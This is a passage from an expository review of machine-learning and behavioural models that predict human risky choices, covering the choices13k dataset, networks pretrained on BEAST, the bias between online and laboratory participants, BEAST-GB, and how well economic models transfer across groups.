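The competitions had at most 210 training problems, too few to show how flexible learners would do with plenty of data. The five researchers who won in 2018 then collected *choices13k*, a dataset of 13,006 lottery problems, about 60 times as many as the 2018 training set. Neural networks trained on most of these problems predict the rest better than BEAST, prospect theory or any other established model the researchers tried. But on the laboratory problems from 2015, networks trained this way do worse than BEAST, because they learned from online participants, whose choices were closer to 50/50 than those of the students in the laboratory.

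### The dataset

Bourgin and colleagues drew the problems at random from the space used in 2015 and recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant faced 20 problems, 16 with feedback and four without. They earned $0.75 plus a bonus of 10% of their winnings from one randomly chosen problem. Anyone who had lost money on that problem got no bonus. The researchers excluded people who had picked the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time.

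*SimBench* (2025) uses Choices13k to test how well language models simulate human answers. It lists 14,711 participants for the dataset, all in the United States, and reproduces one of the problems. Machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and loses $1 otherwise. Machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 otherwise. A is worth $24.65 on average and B $21.10, but only A can lose money.

Each of the dataset's 242,879 judgments summarises one person's repeated choices on one problem. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) counts every choice separately, for a total of over a million.

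On average, about 16 people answered each choices13k problem, compared with 80 for each test problem in the 2015 competition, so the observed choice rates are less precise. If the online participants differed from one another as much as the students did, sampling noise alone would give a perfect model an error of about 0.64 on choices13k, compared with 0.13 in 2015. (Errors here and below are MSE × 100, as in the competition tables.) An error of 1 is therefore a much better score on choices13k than it was in the competition.

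In return, the large number of problems makes the scores more reliable than those from the competitions, which ranked entrants on 60 test problems. Bourgin and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 210 problems from choices13k and scored BEAST on each. Its error varied a lot across these samples, but much less across samples of about 6,500 problems.

### Training a network on BEAST first

In 2015, neural networks given only the raw description of each problem did barely better than always guessing 50%. Bourgin and colleagues got far better results from the same inputs and the same 90 training problems by training a network in three steps.

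1. They generated about 100,000 new problems from the 2015 space, leaving out repeats, problems from the competition itself, and pointless ones such as a choice between two identical lotteries.
2. They ran BEAST on every problem and trained a network to reproduce its answers. This costs nothing except computing time, since nobody has to make any choices.
3. They *fine-tuned* the network, which means that they continued its training on the human choices. They used steps a thousand times smaller than usual, so that the few human data would adjust what the network had learned from BEAST without erasing it.

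They call the result of the second step a *cognitive model prior*. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. Here the prior is a set of starting weights that make the network behave like BEAST. Training can still move the weights anywhere, so enough human data can remove BEAST's influence completely. The prior therefore reduces variance without making the theory's bias permanent.

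Psychological Forest also used BEAST, but someone first had to turn the theory's mechanisms into numerical inputs. A cognitive model prior requires only a program that predicts choices. Once trained, the network uses only the raw description of the problem as input and no longer needs BEAST.

The table compares the networks with the best earlier models on the competitions' test problems.

| Model | 2015 | 2018 |
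|---|---|---|
| BEAST (each year's version) | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Best random forest using theory | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Network with cognitive model prior | 0.53 | 0.48 |

On the 2015 data, the network's error was 24% below the previous best. On the 2018 data, Bourgin and colleagues report a 16% reduction relative to BEAST, but that figure matches the reduction relative to the competition's winner (from 0.57 to 0.48). The reduction relative to BEAST is 31%.

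These scores are impressive, but the test results were already public. Bourgin and colleagues also tried about 20,000 combinations of settings to find the best design for their networks. They warn that researchers who repeatedly use a published test set end up tuning their models to it. Choices13k provided a much larger test.

Other researchers have since used the method. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), for example, reports pretraining models on 20,000 numerical problems labelled by BEAST before applying them to lotteries described in words.

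### How much data it takes to replace the theory

To find out when the prior stops helping, Bourgin and colleagues set aside a fifth of choices13k for testing and trained networks on growing shares of the rest. One set of networks started from random weights and the other from the cognitive model prior. They repeated this for ten random splits of the data.

| Share of training data | Problems, roughly | Random start | Cognitive model prior |
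|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 4% | 420 | 2.0 | 1.38 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.947 | 0.945 |

When trained on about 100 problems, the network that started from random weights had about as high an error as a linear regression trained on all 10,400 problems (4.02). With the same 100 or so problems, the prior cut the network's error by more than half. With 420 problems, the network with the prior did slightly better than a random forest trained on all 10,400 (1.41).

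The advantage then shrank quickly, to 0.09 with a quarter of the training data, 0.03 with half and 0.02 with three quarters. With all the data it was a negligible 0.002, although the network with the prior still needed fewer passes through the data. On these problems, a network could learn nearly everything useful that it would have got from BEAST from a few thousand examples. A typical psychology study has only a few dozen problems, which puts it in the range where the prior helped most.

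The ranking of the learning methods also changed. Random forests had easily beaten neural networks in 2015, but with the full training set, an ordinary network had an error of 1.03, and a network with most of its connections removed had an error of 0.91. If the sampling noise estimate of 0.64 is about right, most of the remaining error is noise that no model could predict.

### From expected utility to an unconstrained network

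A network that predicts well does not explain much. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used the same dataset to find which assumptions of the classic theories make predictions less accurate. They built a series of models, each able to learn something that the previous one assumed.

| Model | What it computes | What the network learns |
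|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | Sum of u(x) × p for each lottery | The utility function u |
| Neural prospect theory | Sum of u(x) × π(p) for each lottery | u and the probability weighting π |
| Value-based | One value for each lottery, from all its prizes and probabilities | How prizes and probabilities combine |
| Context-dependent | The choice rate, from everything about both lotteries | Everything |

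The first three models apply the usual choice rule to the two lotteries' values, with one parameter that sets how closely choices follow values. The fourth is an ordinary neural network with two layers of 32 units. If the value-based model predicted as well as the context-dependent one, it would suggest that people value each lottery separately, but if it did worse, how people value one lottery must depend on the other.

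Peterson and colleagues left out problems with hidden probabilities and problems without feedback, leaving 9,831 problems. They trained each model on about 9,000 of these, tested it on the remaining 1,000 or so, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

The learned utility function looked much like the ones economists had proposed. Extra money added less and less utility, and gains and losses had different effects. The learned function predicted choices better than any of the proposed formulas, and the network needed only a quarter of the data, about 2,500 problems, to learn it. The model correctly predicted the majority's choice in 81.41% of problems.

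Neural prospect theory raised this to 82.33%. A fifth of the data was enough to learn a probability weighting function that beat the published ones. The learned function gave too much weight to low and medium probabilities, as prospect theory predicts, but much less so than in most earlier studies. Peterson and colleagues attribute the weaker effect partly to the wider range of problems. Fitting prospect theory to the 2018 competition problems had also weakened its distinctive features.

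The 1992 version of prospect theory, which weights the chance of doing at least as well as each prize, predicted choices better than the simpler version when the training set was as small as those used in the competitions. With more data, it did slightly worse. Unlike the simpler version, it can never predict that people will favour a plainly worse option, and a restriction like that helps most when data are scarce.

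Removing the formula altogether helped more. The value-based model improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory had improved on expected utility. The context-dependent network brought the largest improvement and correctly predicted the majority choice in 84.81% of problems. More flexible models also needed more data. When trained on as few problems as earlier studies had used, the networks generally predicted worse than the theories devised by people. BEAST was the best of those theories, but it fell behind the context-dependent network as the training set grew. Peterson and colleagues also tested 21 other published theories, none of which beat prospect theory.

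The network that dropped nearly all the theory raised accuracy only from 81% to 85%, but this measure just records which option a model expects most people to choose. A model that predicts 55% when the true rate is 95% is scored as correct. *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) reports that, on the same 9,831 problems, neural expected utility has a squared error of 2.22 and the best model from the 2021 paper has 1.14, about half as much. So the flexible models' main advantage was in predicting how large the majority would be.

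A better curve for u or π would probably not make prospect theory as accurate as the context-dependent network. Neural prospect theory already learned both curves from the data, and it still predicted the majority choice correctly on fewer problems.

### A mixture of familiar theories

To find out which parts of the context mattered, Peterson and colleagues let u and π in the prospect theory formula change with the problem. Letting the utility of a prize depend on the other prizes in the same lottery helped only a little, but letting it depend on the prizes in both lotteries helped a great deal. Including probabilities as well added little. People seem to judge a $20 prize partly by the other amounts offered in the two lotteries.

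The classic theories fell furthest behind the network on problems in which one lottery was better in every respect, and on problems that set a likely loss against a very uncertain lottery. These failures led to a model much simpler than the network, called a *mixture of theories*. It has two utility functions and two probability weighting functions. Two small neural networks take both lotteries as input and set the weight given to each function. If one lottery is better in every respect, the model skips these calculations and predicts a fixed choice rate learned from the data.

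The model learned two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that makes losses count for more. It also learned two probability weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities as they are and one that overweights small ones. It can therefore behave like expected value theory on some problems and like prospect theory on others. The largest prize, the smallest prize and the spread of the prizes best predict which utility function it uses. The smallest prize and the number of possible losses best predict which weighting function it uses.

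The mixture correctly predicted 84.15% of majorities, and its squared error was slightly lower than the context-dependent network's, with fewer training problems. That makes it a good example of a hybrid, since theory supplied the pieces and the data determined when each applies. Fine-tuned to individual participants, it had an average error of 5.8 on their other choices, compared with 6.3 for prospect theory. This is a modest improvement, but none of the methods entered in the 2018 competition's individual track had beaten the assumption that everybody chooses like the average person. (The two results used different data and different baselines, so they do not contradict each other.)

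Peterson and colleagues concluded that limited data may have kept psychological theories too simple. Their results support this for choices13k, and they replicated the main findings with 1,000 new problems and new participants.

### The same networks on laboratory data

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, asked whether a model trained on choices13k could predict the choices of the students in the 2015 competition. The problems in the two datasets came from almost the same space, so a general theory of choice should have done well on both. The researchers trained several models on one dataset or the other and tested them on both. The random forests in the table also used theory-based inputs.

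| Model | Training data | Error on 2015 test | Error on choices13k test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 2015 | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Random forest | 2015 | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Network with cognitive model prior | 2015 | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Random forest | choices13k | 1.44 | 1.03 |
| Network with cognitive model prior | choices13k | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Same network, random start | choices13k | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Context-dependent network | choices13k | 2.01 | 1.33 |

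Every model did much better on the dataset it learned from. The context-dependent network trained on more than 100 times as many problems as BEAST, yet its error on the students' choices was twice as large. The network trained on the students' choices had the lowest error on the 2015 test problems and the highest on choices13k. Sampling noise accounts for only about 0.5 of that difference.

Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation. The networks trained on choices13k predicted its held-out problems almost as well as its training problems, and the random forests show the same pattern. Since the problems were so similar, the most likely explanation is that the online participants responded differently to the same kinds of problem (a response shift). BEAST's poor score on choices13k also fits this explanation, because although the model is based on a theory, its parameters were estimated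 from the students' choices.

The cognitive model prior did help with the shift, reducing the error of a network trained on choices13k from 1.94 to 1.38 on the laboratory problems, although BEAST alone would still have done better. In Bourgin and colleagues' tests, the prior made almost no difference once the network had all the training data. Thomas and colleagues found that it also reduced the error on choices13k itself, from 1.30 to 1.00, but their randomly initialized network was clearly weaker than the original one, perhaps because they had to reconstruct some details of its training. It is therefore hard to say how much of the benefit on the laboratory problems would remain with a better network.

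### The pull towards 50/50

The two datasets have few problems in common, so Thomas and colleagues could not compare the participants' answers directly. Instead, they compared the predictions of two networks, one trained on each dataset, for all the problems in choices13k. They then looked for features of the problems that could explain the differences between the predictions.

The raw settings of the problems accounted for 12% of the variance in these differences. Adding simple comparisons, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49%, and adding quantities from psychological theories raised it to 58%. The most informative features all measured how much better one option was than the other. When one option was clearly better, the network trained on the students predicted that nearly everyone would take it, while the network trained on the online participants predicted choice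 rates closer to 50%.

The clearest cases are problems with *stochastic dominance*, in which one option is at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for some amounts. Suppose option A pays $96 with a 90% chance, $14 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 5% chance, while option B pays $96 with an 85% chance, $90 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 10% chance. A gives a better chance of at least $96 and a better chance of more than $12, and there is no amount that B is more likely to reach. A is therefore the better choice for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk.

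About 16% of the problems in choices13k have a dominant option. In 95% of such problems in the 2015 data, between 84% and 100% of choices went to the dominant option. In choices13k, the corresponding range was 62% to 97%. BEAST was bound to predict these choices13k results poorly, because it reduces its random noise when one option dominates.

Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were making the same kinds of choices as the students, but with more noise. To test this, they took the network trained on the students' choices, left its weights alone and changed its predictions in two ways. First, they shrank the *log-odds* of each prediction, which is the logarithm of the chance of choosing one option divided by the chance of choosing the other. This pulls predictions towards 50% and represents less careful comparison. Second, they assumed that some participants choose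 at random. If q is the network's prediction after the shrinking, the final prediction is

P = g × 0.5 + (1 − g) × q

where g is the share of participants who guess. Fitting the model to choices13k gave g = 0.276 and a shrinking factor of 0.62.

| Prediction for students | After shrinking | After adding guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 55% |
| 95% | 86% | 76% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

The adjustment barely affects close choices but greatly changes lopsided ones, where the two networks disagreed. It reduced the laboratory network's error on the choices13k test problems from 2.77 to 1.53. The best network trained directly on choices13k had an error of 1.00, so the adjustment's two extra parameters closed about 70% of the gap. However, the adjustment raised the error in predicting the students' choices from 0.53 to 1.43.

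This suggests another reading of Bourgin and colleagues' learning curve. With only about 100 problems from choices13k, their network with the prior had an error of 1.6, compared with 2.53 for BEAST and 1.53 for the noise model. From those first problems, the network may mainly have learned how noisy its new population was, a simple correction that needs little data. The later problems could then have refined its predictions of how people choose. Nobody seems to have tested this, but comparing the network's predictions with BEAST's at each stage would be an easy test.

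### How good is the noise explanation?

The noise model is plausible and fits well with only two parameters, but that does not prove that 27.6% of the participants were guessing. The data Thomas and colleagues used contain only the average choice rate for each problem, and these averages would look the same whether 27.6% of people guessed all the time or everybody guessed 27.6% of the time. Records of each person's answers could distinguish these possibilities. The original filter removed people who kept choosing the same side, but someone who clicked at random would usually have passed it.

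The model also applies the same amount of noise to every problem. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) analyses lottery data that include Peterson and colleagues' dataset and finds that people become less consistent as a comparison gets harder. When they saw the same problem again, they changed their answer 16% of the time for the simplest trade-offs and nearly 30% of the time for the most complex. A model with varying noise might close more of the gap. The present one can never predict that more than 86% of people will choose the same option, and some dominant options in choices13k did better than that. (With about 16 people per problem, chance would produce some of these high rates.)

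The online participants were also American workers rather than Israeli students, made fewer choices on each problem, and played for smaller stakes. Since their bonus could not fall below zero, a worker choosing between two certain losses had no financial reason to prefer the smaller one. That alone could push some choices towards 50/50. It is probably not the full explanation, because one of the two utility functions that Peterson and colleagues' mixture learned shows clear aversion to losses, so people did not treat all losses as zero.

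Seror reached a similar conclusion with a different model. In the random rule model, people switch between 12 simple rules, such as "choose the option with the better worst outcome". Two of the rules ignore the lotteries, one by always picking the left option and the other by always picking the right. A formula fitted to the data sets the weight of each rule on each kind of problem. On choices13k, the model has an error of 1.17, almost as low as the 1.14 of the mixture of theories, and about half of the weight goes to the two rules that ignore the lotteries. If that half is split evenly between left and right, predictions can only range from 25% to 75%. Seror interprets the weight on these two rules as evidence of substantial inattention. It is considerably higher than Thomas and colleagues' estimate of 27.6% guessing, but their model also includes the shrinking, and the two models define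 inattention differently. In both models, much of the behaviour in choices13k has little to do with the lotteries.

### What remains of the 2021 result

Peterson and colleagues' main comparison still holds despite Thomas and colleagues' findings. On new problems answered by the same population, the flexible models predicted better than the classic theories, and their advantage grew with more data. For predicting what people will do on a website for small stakes, choices13k may be a better guide than a laboratory experiment. Laboratory data are also not always more reliable. Thomas and colleagues cite one study in which Mechanical Turk workers passed more attention checks than laboratory participants did, although they also cite research much more critical of data collected on the platform.

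The findings undermine the idea that the networks had discovered a general theory of risky choice. For example, the fixed choice rate that the mixture of theories uses for dominated options seems to describe this group of participants rather than people in general. Peterson and colleagues' replication with 1,000 new problems does not settle the question, because they also recruited those participants online, through a different platform, Prolific.

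It is less clear how much of the flexible models' lead over prospect theory came from learning the noise. The expected utility and prospect theory models had a single noise parameter, which moves all predictions towards or away from 50% together. Guessing instead limits how lopsided the choices can get. A network can learn this limit from the data, but the classic models could be made to imitate it only by distorting their utility or weighting functions. Rerunning the comparison with a guessing parameter in every model would show how much of the lead remains. I expect it would shrink but not vanish, because letting utilities depend on the prizes in both lotteries helped so much, and guessing alone does not obviously produce that pattern.

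The two teams disagree less about method than this might suggest. In a press release on idw, a German science news service, Thomas and colleagues stressed that artificial intelligence still cannot easily automate cognitive science. They had used concepts from economics and psychology to find the cause of the mismatch, after failing to find it with SHAP, a standard tool for explaining a network's predictions. But Peterson and colleagues had also relied on human judgment to build their series of models and design the mixture, and they wrote that turning their results into an account of how people decide would take more of it.

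Thomas and colleagues tested only the least constrained of the 2021 models on the laboratory data, so they left open whether the models with more theory would transfer better. Seror later tested the mixture of theories on the competition data, and its predictions became much worse. The random rule model transferred well, which is a little surprising because it puts so much weight on inattention. One possible reason is that this weight rises with the difficulty of the trade-off, so the model can still make confident predictions about easy choices. Seror also fitted both models to artificially scrambled data. The mixture could fit much of the meaningless variation, while the rule model could fit almost none of it. Although the mixture was built from familiar theories, it failed to transfer because the networks that choose between those theories were flexible enough to learn the peculiarities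 of one dataset.

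## BEAST-GB: adding theory to machine learning when data are plentiful

Starting a neural network from BEAST made almost no difference once the network had all of choices13k to learn from, which suggests that theory helps only when data are scarce. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, using BEAST-GB, the hybrid that won the 2018 competition. On choices13k, BEAST-GB predicts slightly better than a neural network trained on 50 times as many problems. It also does well on a collection of experiments where BEAST alone predicts poorly. But most of BEAST-GB's lead over the network on the full dataset does not come from BEAST, and a version of prospect theory comes within a percentage point of BEAST-GB on the collection of experiments.

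### How boosting corrects BEAST

BEAST-GB uses the same inputs as Psychological Forest, about 30 for each problem: the raw settings, simple comparisons, BEAST's ingredients and BEAST's own prediction. BEAST is unchanged from 2015, so it simulates the same population of agents for every new dataset. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists the fixed values, which allow each simulated agent at most three mental samples and noise with a standard deviation of up to 7.

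Gradient boosting then builds its prediction in small steps:

new prediction = old prediction + η × tree

Each tree estimates the errors remaining in the current predictions, and η sets how much of that estimate to add. For choices13k, Plonsky and colleagues set η to 0.01 and used 1,900 trees, each at most six splits deep. The detailed figures here come from their 2024 preprint. If the current predictions for a group of problems are 10 percentage points too high, a tree that isolates the group lowers them by 0.1 points. A hundred such trees would remove 63% of the error.

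Suppose BEAST predicts that 95% of people will take the better option in a group of easy problems, but only 80% do. A tree can split on BEAST's prediction and lower all predictions above 90%. Further splits can give a separate correction to problems in which one option is better in every respect. The trees only have to learn where BEAST is wrong and by how much, which takes fewer examples than learning from scratch which option people prefer.

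The hybrid learns its corrections only from BEAST's errors in the training data. Its trees, like those in a random forest, treat a prize above the training range the same as the largest one within it. BEAST can still compute a choice rate for such a problem, and because choice rates are always between 0 and 1, the training data will usually contain similar ones. The hybrid then applies its usual correction, which helps only if BEAST makes the same kind of error at high stakes. It also applies the same corrections to a new population, even if that population reacts differently.

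### Choices13k with and without the theory

Plonsky and colleagues used the same 9,831 problems and the same testing procedure as Peterson and colleagues. Errors are again MSE × 100.

| Model | Training problems | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent network | About 8,850 | 1.13 |
| BEAST-GB | 176 | 1.11 |
| BEAST-GB without any BEAST-based inputs | About 8,850 | 0.915 |
| BEAST-GB without BEAST's ingredients | About 8,850 | 0.877 |
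| BEAST-GB without BEAST's prediction | About 8,850 | 0.856 |
| BEAST-GB | About 8,850 | 0.842 |

The full model is 96.2% complete, so little predictable variation remains. Removing BEAST's prediction made no significant difference, but removing the ingredients did. With the 210 training problems of 2018, removing BEAST's prediction more than doubled the error and cut completeness from 92.6% to 82.8%, while removing the ingredients raised the error by only 18%. With thousands of problems, the model can apparently learn how to combine the ingredients without BEAST's prediction, but it still benefits from having them.

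That benefit is modest. BEAST-GB's error is 0.288 below the network's, and removing everything based on BEAST raises it by only 0.073, about a quarter of the gap. The rest of the gap must come from gradient boosting and the simple comparisons. A better network might also have closed much of it. Bourgin and colleagues' best network had an error of 0.91 on all of choices13k, though that includes problems with hidden odds or no feedback, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

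The result with 176 problems is better evidence for theory than the small improvement with 9,000, although even here BEAST brought in lessons from 90 laboratory problems and years of earlier experiments. The 176-problem result is also more useful to someone who can test only a few dozen or a few hundred cases, such as an employer piloting a bonus scheme.

### Retraining BEAST itself

With its parameters from 2015, BEAST is only 65.8% complete on choices13k. Refitting it is slow because the model has to simulate a crowd of agents for every problem and every candidate set of parameters. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* (Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky, 2024) therefore rewrites BEAST as AS-BEAST, a differentiable function, so its output changes smoothly with its parameters. A computer can then fit AS-BEAST by gradient descent, the method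 used to train neural networks. It calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it.

Shoshan and colleagues report that AS-BEAST predicts choices13k about as well as deep neural networks while keeping parameters psychologists can interpret. Plonsky and colleagues report a completeness of 88.3% for a retrained version of BEAST, and cite *BEAST-Net* (2023), an earlier paper by the same team in which a neural network supplies BEAST's parameters. Retraining thus closed about three quarters of the gap between the original BEAST and BEAST-GB.

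Much of BEAST's poor score on choices13k therefore seems to come from parameters that suited the students of 2015 rather than from its mechanisms. This fits Thomas and colleagues' finding that the online participants' choices were closer to 50/50. BEAST predicts much less accurately than a network trained on thousands of problems when its parameters are fixed, but roughly as well when it can learn from the same problems. That version is no longer purely hand-written, because a neural network sets its parameters.

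### Experiments on which BEAST fails

Both datasets so far contain the kind of problem that Erev and colleagues designed BEAST for. In 2022, He, Analytis and Bhatia compared dozens of theories on a very different collection of experiments. Plonsky and colleagues used 15 of these experiments, from seven papers, with 1,565 problems in total. Participants saw two fully described lotteries with at most two outcomes each, chose once and got no feedback.

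The models had to predict how new people would choose on new problems. For each experiment, Plonsky and colleagues divided the participants into five groups and the problems into ten sets. They trained the models on four groups' answers to nine sets, then predicted the fifth group's choice rates on the tenth set, and repeated this for all 50 combinations.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| BEAST, not retrained | 36% |
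| Best of 53 behavioural models (a version of prospect theory) | 93.8% |
| BEAST-GB | 94.8% |

BEAST's predictions were far off, but they put the problems in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.819 between predicted and observed choice rates. Suppose BEAST predicts 70%, 85% and 95% for three problems on which the actual rates are 52%, 58% and 66%. All three predictions are too high, but a few tree splits can convert each to the correct rate. According to a SHAP analysis, BEAST's prediction was the most important of BEAST-GB's inputs. Retraining BEAST-GB without it made the model only slightly worse, apparently because the other inputs, many of them also based on BEAST, made up for most of the loss.

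BEAST-GB beat all 53 behavioural models. Its lead over the best of them was statistically significant but only one percentage point. The comparison may have favoured BEAST-GB because it trained directly on group choice rates, while the researchers had fitted the other models to one person at a time and then averaged their predictions. When the test used the same people as the training data, BEAST-GB's lead was smaller, though still significant.

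### Theory built for one kind of problem

Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, examined why BEAST did so badly. They refitted it to individual participants and found that it predicted reasonably well when lotteries could involve losses, but poorly when all prizes were gains. Most of the poor performance came from experiments by Neil Stewart and colleagues, designed to show how the set of lotteries in an experiment can change people's choices.

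BEAST gives the difference in expected value the same weight as the average of the mental samples. In many of these experiments, people's choices depended very little on expected value, but BEAST has no parameter to reduce that weight. It also has to use its three biased tools equally often.

Agassi and Plonsky built a looser version, AdaBEAST, which drops the expected value term, lets each tool have its own frequency, and lets some agents draw many mental samples. An agent who draws many unbiased samples will still get close to the expected value, so the model can produce that behaviour where people show it. In a comparison with 58 other models, AdaBEAST ranked fifth on the experiments with losses and tenth on those with only gains. No model was significantly better than AdaBEAST on either kind of experiment at predicting people whose choices were not used in fitting.

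The model therefore failed less because it assumes that people sample outcomes mentally than because its weights were fixed to keep it simple. Those weights were reasonable for the competitions, where the options in random problems often differed in expected value by several shekels. On problems designed to bring out a particular effect, fixing them can be the main source of error. How biased a structured model is depends on the problems, so a good score on one set, even a broad one, does not show that its fixed parts will suit another.

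Prospect theory had the opposite experience. On the 2018 competition's problems without feedback or hidden odds, gradient boosting was 90% complete with BEAST's prediction as an input but only 67% with prospect theory's. On the 15 experiments, prospect theory reached 93.8% with no help from machine learning. Agassi and Plonsky suggest that flexibility helped, because prospect theory can fit the peculiarities of one person in one experiment. In the two experiments that used only randomly drawn problems, AdaBEAST beat all 58 of the other models. (One of these experiments came from BEAST's own authors.)

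This complicates a recent argument from the competitions' founder. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* (Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan, 2026) argues that peer review has kept researchers attached to prospect theory's assumptions and that open competitions would reward better ones. It also questions what anyone can learn from understanding models that consistently predict poorly. Prospect theory predicted poorly in the competitions but not on these experiments, so its assumptions may be adequate for simple described lotteries and fail elsewhere. The paper also accepts that a complex machine learning model that wins a competition may add little to understanding, which is a fair worry about a model with 1,800 trees.

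### Predicting an experiment left out of training

Plonsky and colleagues next predicted each of the 15 experiments using BEAST-GB trained only on the other 14. The average error was 1.71, a completeness of 85.3%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across experiments. That is worse than the 94.8% it achieved when trained on data from the same experiment, but far better than BEAST alone.

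Some problems appeared in more than one experiment, which allowed a second test. Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST-GB with a simple forecast that people would choose a lottery at the same rate in one experiment as in another. If 60% chose it in the first, for example, the forecast for the second was also 60%. Across 762 cases, BEAST-GB's error was 1.23, about 10% lower than the simple forecast's, a significant improvement that none of the behavioural models achieved.

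Chance explains at least part of BEAST-GB's advantage over a direct observation of the same choice. Between 15 and 122 people answered each problem. If the true rate is 60%, the expected squared error of the observed rate is 1.6 with 15 people and 0.2 with 122. BEAST-GB's lead was only about 0.14. As Plonsky and colleagues recognise, a model that draws on many similar problems averages out much of this noise, so it could predict better without capturing any differences between the experiments. Such a model would still be useful to someone with only a small pilot study.

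The training data also often included an experiment closely related to the left-out one, because seven of the 15 experiments came from a single paper by Stewart and colleagues and two were sessions of the same experiment. Leaving out whole papers would be a harder test. All but one of the experiments took place in laboratories, so the test provides little evidence about how well a model transfers between online workers and students. Thomas and colleagues' random forest, which had theory-based inputs too, did worse than BEAST on the students' choices after training on choices13k.

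### Lotteries described in words

In all these tests, the models received exact prizes and probabilities. Outside experiments, people often have only a description, such as an advertisement or a warning. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* covers 1,000 problems in which a language model had rewritten numerical lotteries as sentences without numbers. In one problem, the first option paid 1 for sure and was described favorably as consistent, but with no chance of surprisingly high rewards. The second paid 5 with a 23% chance and 2 otherwise, and was recommended to risk-takers. The second option always pays more, but a reader can't tell that from the descriptions.

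About 31 people recruited online answered each problem. Marantz and Plonsky trained several kinds of model on 900 problems and tested them on the other 100.

| Approach | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained on the descriptions and on human choices between numerical lotteries | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o trained on the descriptions only | 1.21 |
| GPT-4o trained on the descriptions and on BEAST's predictions for 20,000 numerical lotteries | 1.23 |
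| Neural network using numerical representations of the text | 1.38 |
| Language model answering as a participant | 1.70 |
| The same, with personalities based on BEAST | 2.20 |
| Gradient boosting with BEAST-based features | 3.95 |

GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, had the lowest error. Its best result was 72% below the error of the model using BEAST-based features. That was also fairly close to the minimum error that sampling noise allows, since with 31 people per problem, sampling alone produces an error of 0.77 when the true rate is 60%.

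The last row is a poor test of BEAST as a theory, because BEAST needs numbers that the descriptions do not contain. Marantz and Plonsky had a language model read each pair of descriptions and judge, for example, which option had the better worst outcome. They then used these judgments as the inputs to gradient boosting. The judgments recorded which option looked better but not by how much, and they left out any other information in the wording.

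The ranking reversed on numerical lotteries. Marantz and Plonsky trained BEAST-GB and GPT-4o on 935 choices13k problems without feedback and tested them on 104. BEAST-GB had an error of 0.94 (0.92 in the paper's text), compared with 1.04 for GPT-4o. This is a narrow win, because the gap is only about 10% on a small test set and both methods predicted the majority's choice in 89% of problems.

In the first three rows of the table, adding 20,000 numerical problems labelled by BEAST did not help GPT-4o, whereas adding human choices on fewer than 1,000 problems did. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, one possible reason is that online participants made both the added human choices and the choices in the test, while BEAST's labels imitate the choices of the 2015 laboratory students.

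## Predicting risk preferences in new groups of people and new lotteries

When Plonsky and colleagues left an experiment out of BEAST-GB's training data, the model could still learn from 14 others, often including a closely related one. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues set a harder test in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2025). They fitted models to one group's answers, then predicted the answers of another group, which often faced different lotteries. Within a single group, two flexible learners predicted slightly better than expected utility and prospect theory. Across groups, the flexible learners' errors were sometimes several times as large. That difference seems to come mostly from the new lotteries and only a little from the new people.

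### The 44 groups and the four models

The data come from 44 groups of participants, or pools, in 14 experimental papers. Twelve papers supply one pool each, one supplies two, and a comparison of 30 countries by l'Haridon and Vieider supplies the other 30. Participants saw a lottery with two possible prizes and stated the guaranteed amount they considered equally good, which economists call the *certainty equivalent*. Someone who finds $4 as good as an even chance of $10 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of $4.

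The pools contain between 72 and 8,906 answers and average about 2,750. They differ in their lotteries as well as their people. One pool covers a single lottery and another covers 66, and some include only gains while others also include losses. Andrews and colleagues converted all prizes to dollars, adjusting for what money buys in each country.

Both structured models first compute a lottery's value and then convert it back into money:

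certainty equivalent = v⁻¹( w(p)·v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))·v(z₂) )

Here z₁ and z₂ are the prizes, p is the probability of z₁, and v⁻¹ gives the sure amount that has a certain value. Expected utility leaves probabilities as they are, so w(p) = p, and fits one parameter for the curvature of v. The version of prospect theory used here fits four. Two set the curvature for gains and losses, and the other two shape the weighting function:

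w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

People with a lower γ are less sensitive to differences between middling probabilities, and a higher δ raises all the weights. This version has no separate parameter for loss aversion.

The flexible learners were a random forest and *kernel regression*, which predicts from the training answers, giving more weight to answers about lotteries similar to the new one. Both received only three numbers per lottery: the two prizes and the probability of z₁.

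### Transfer error and its forecast interval

The *transfer error* is a model's error on a target pool after training on a different one. Andrews and colleagues report it as the square root of the mean squared error, so it is in dollars. They also report two ratios, because some pools are harder to predict than others. *Transfer shortfall* divides the transfer error by the lowest error any of the models achieves when fitted to the target pool. *Transfer deterioration* divides the transfer error by the same model's error when fitted to the target pool. A ratio of 1 means that training on a different pool did not increase the error.

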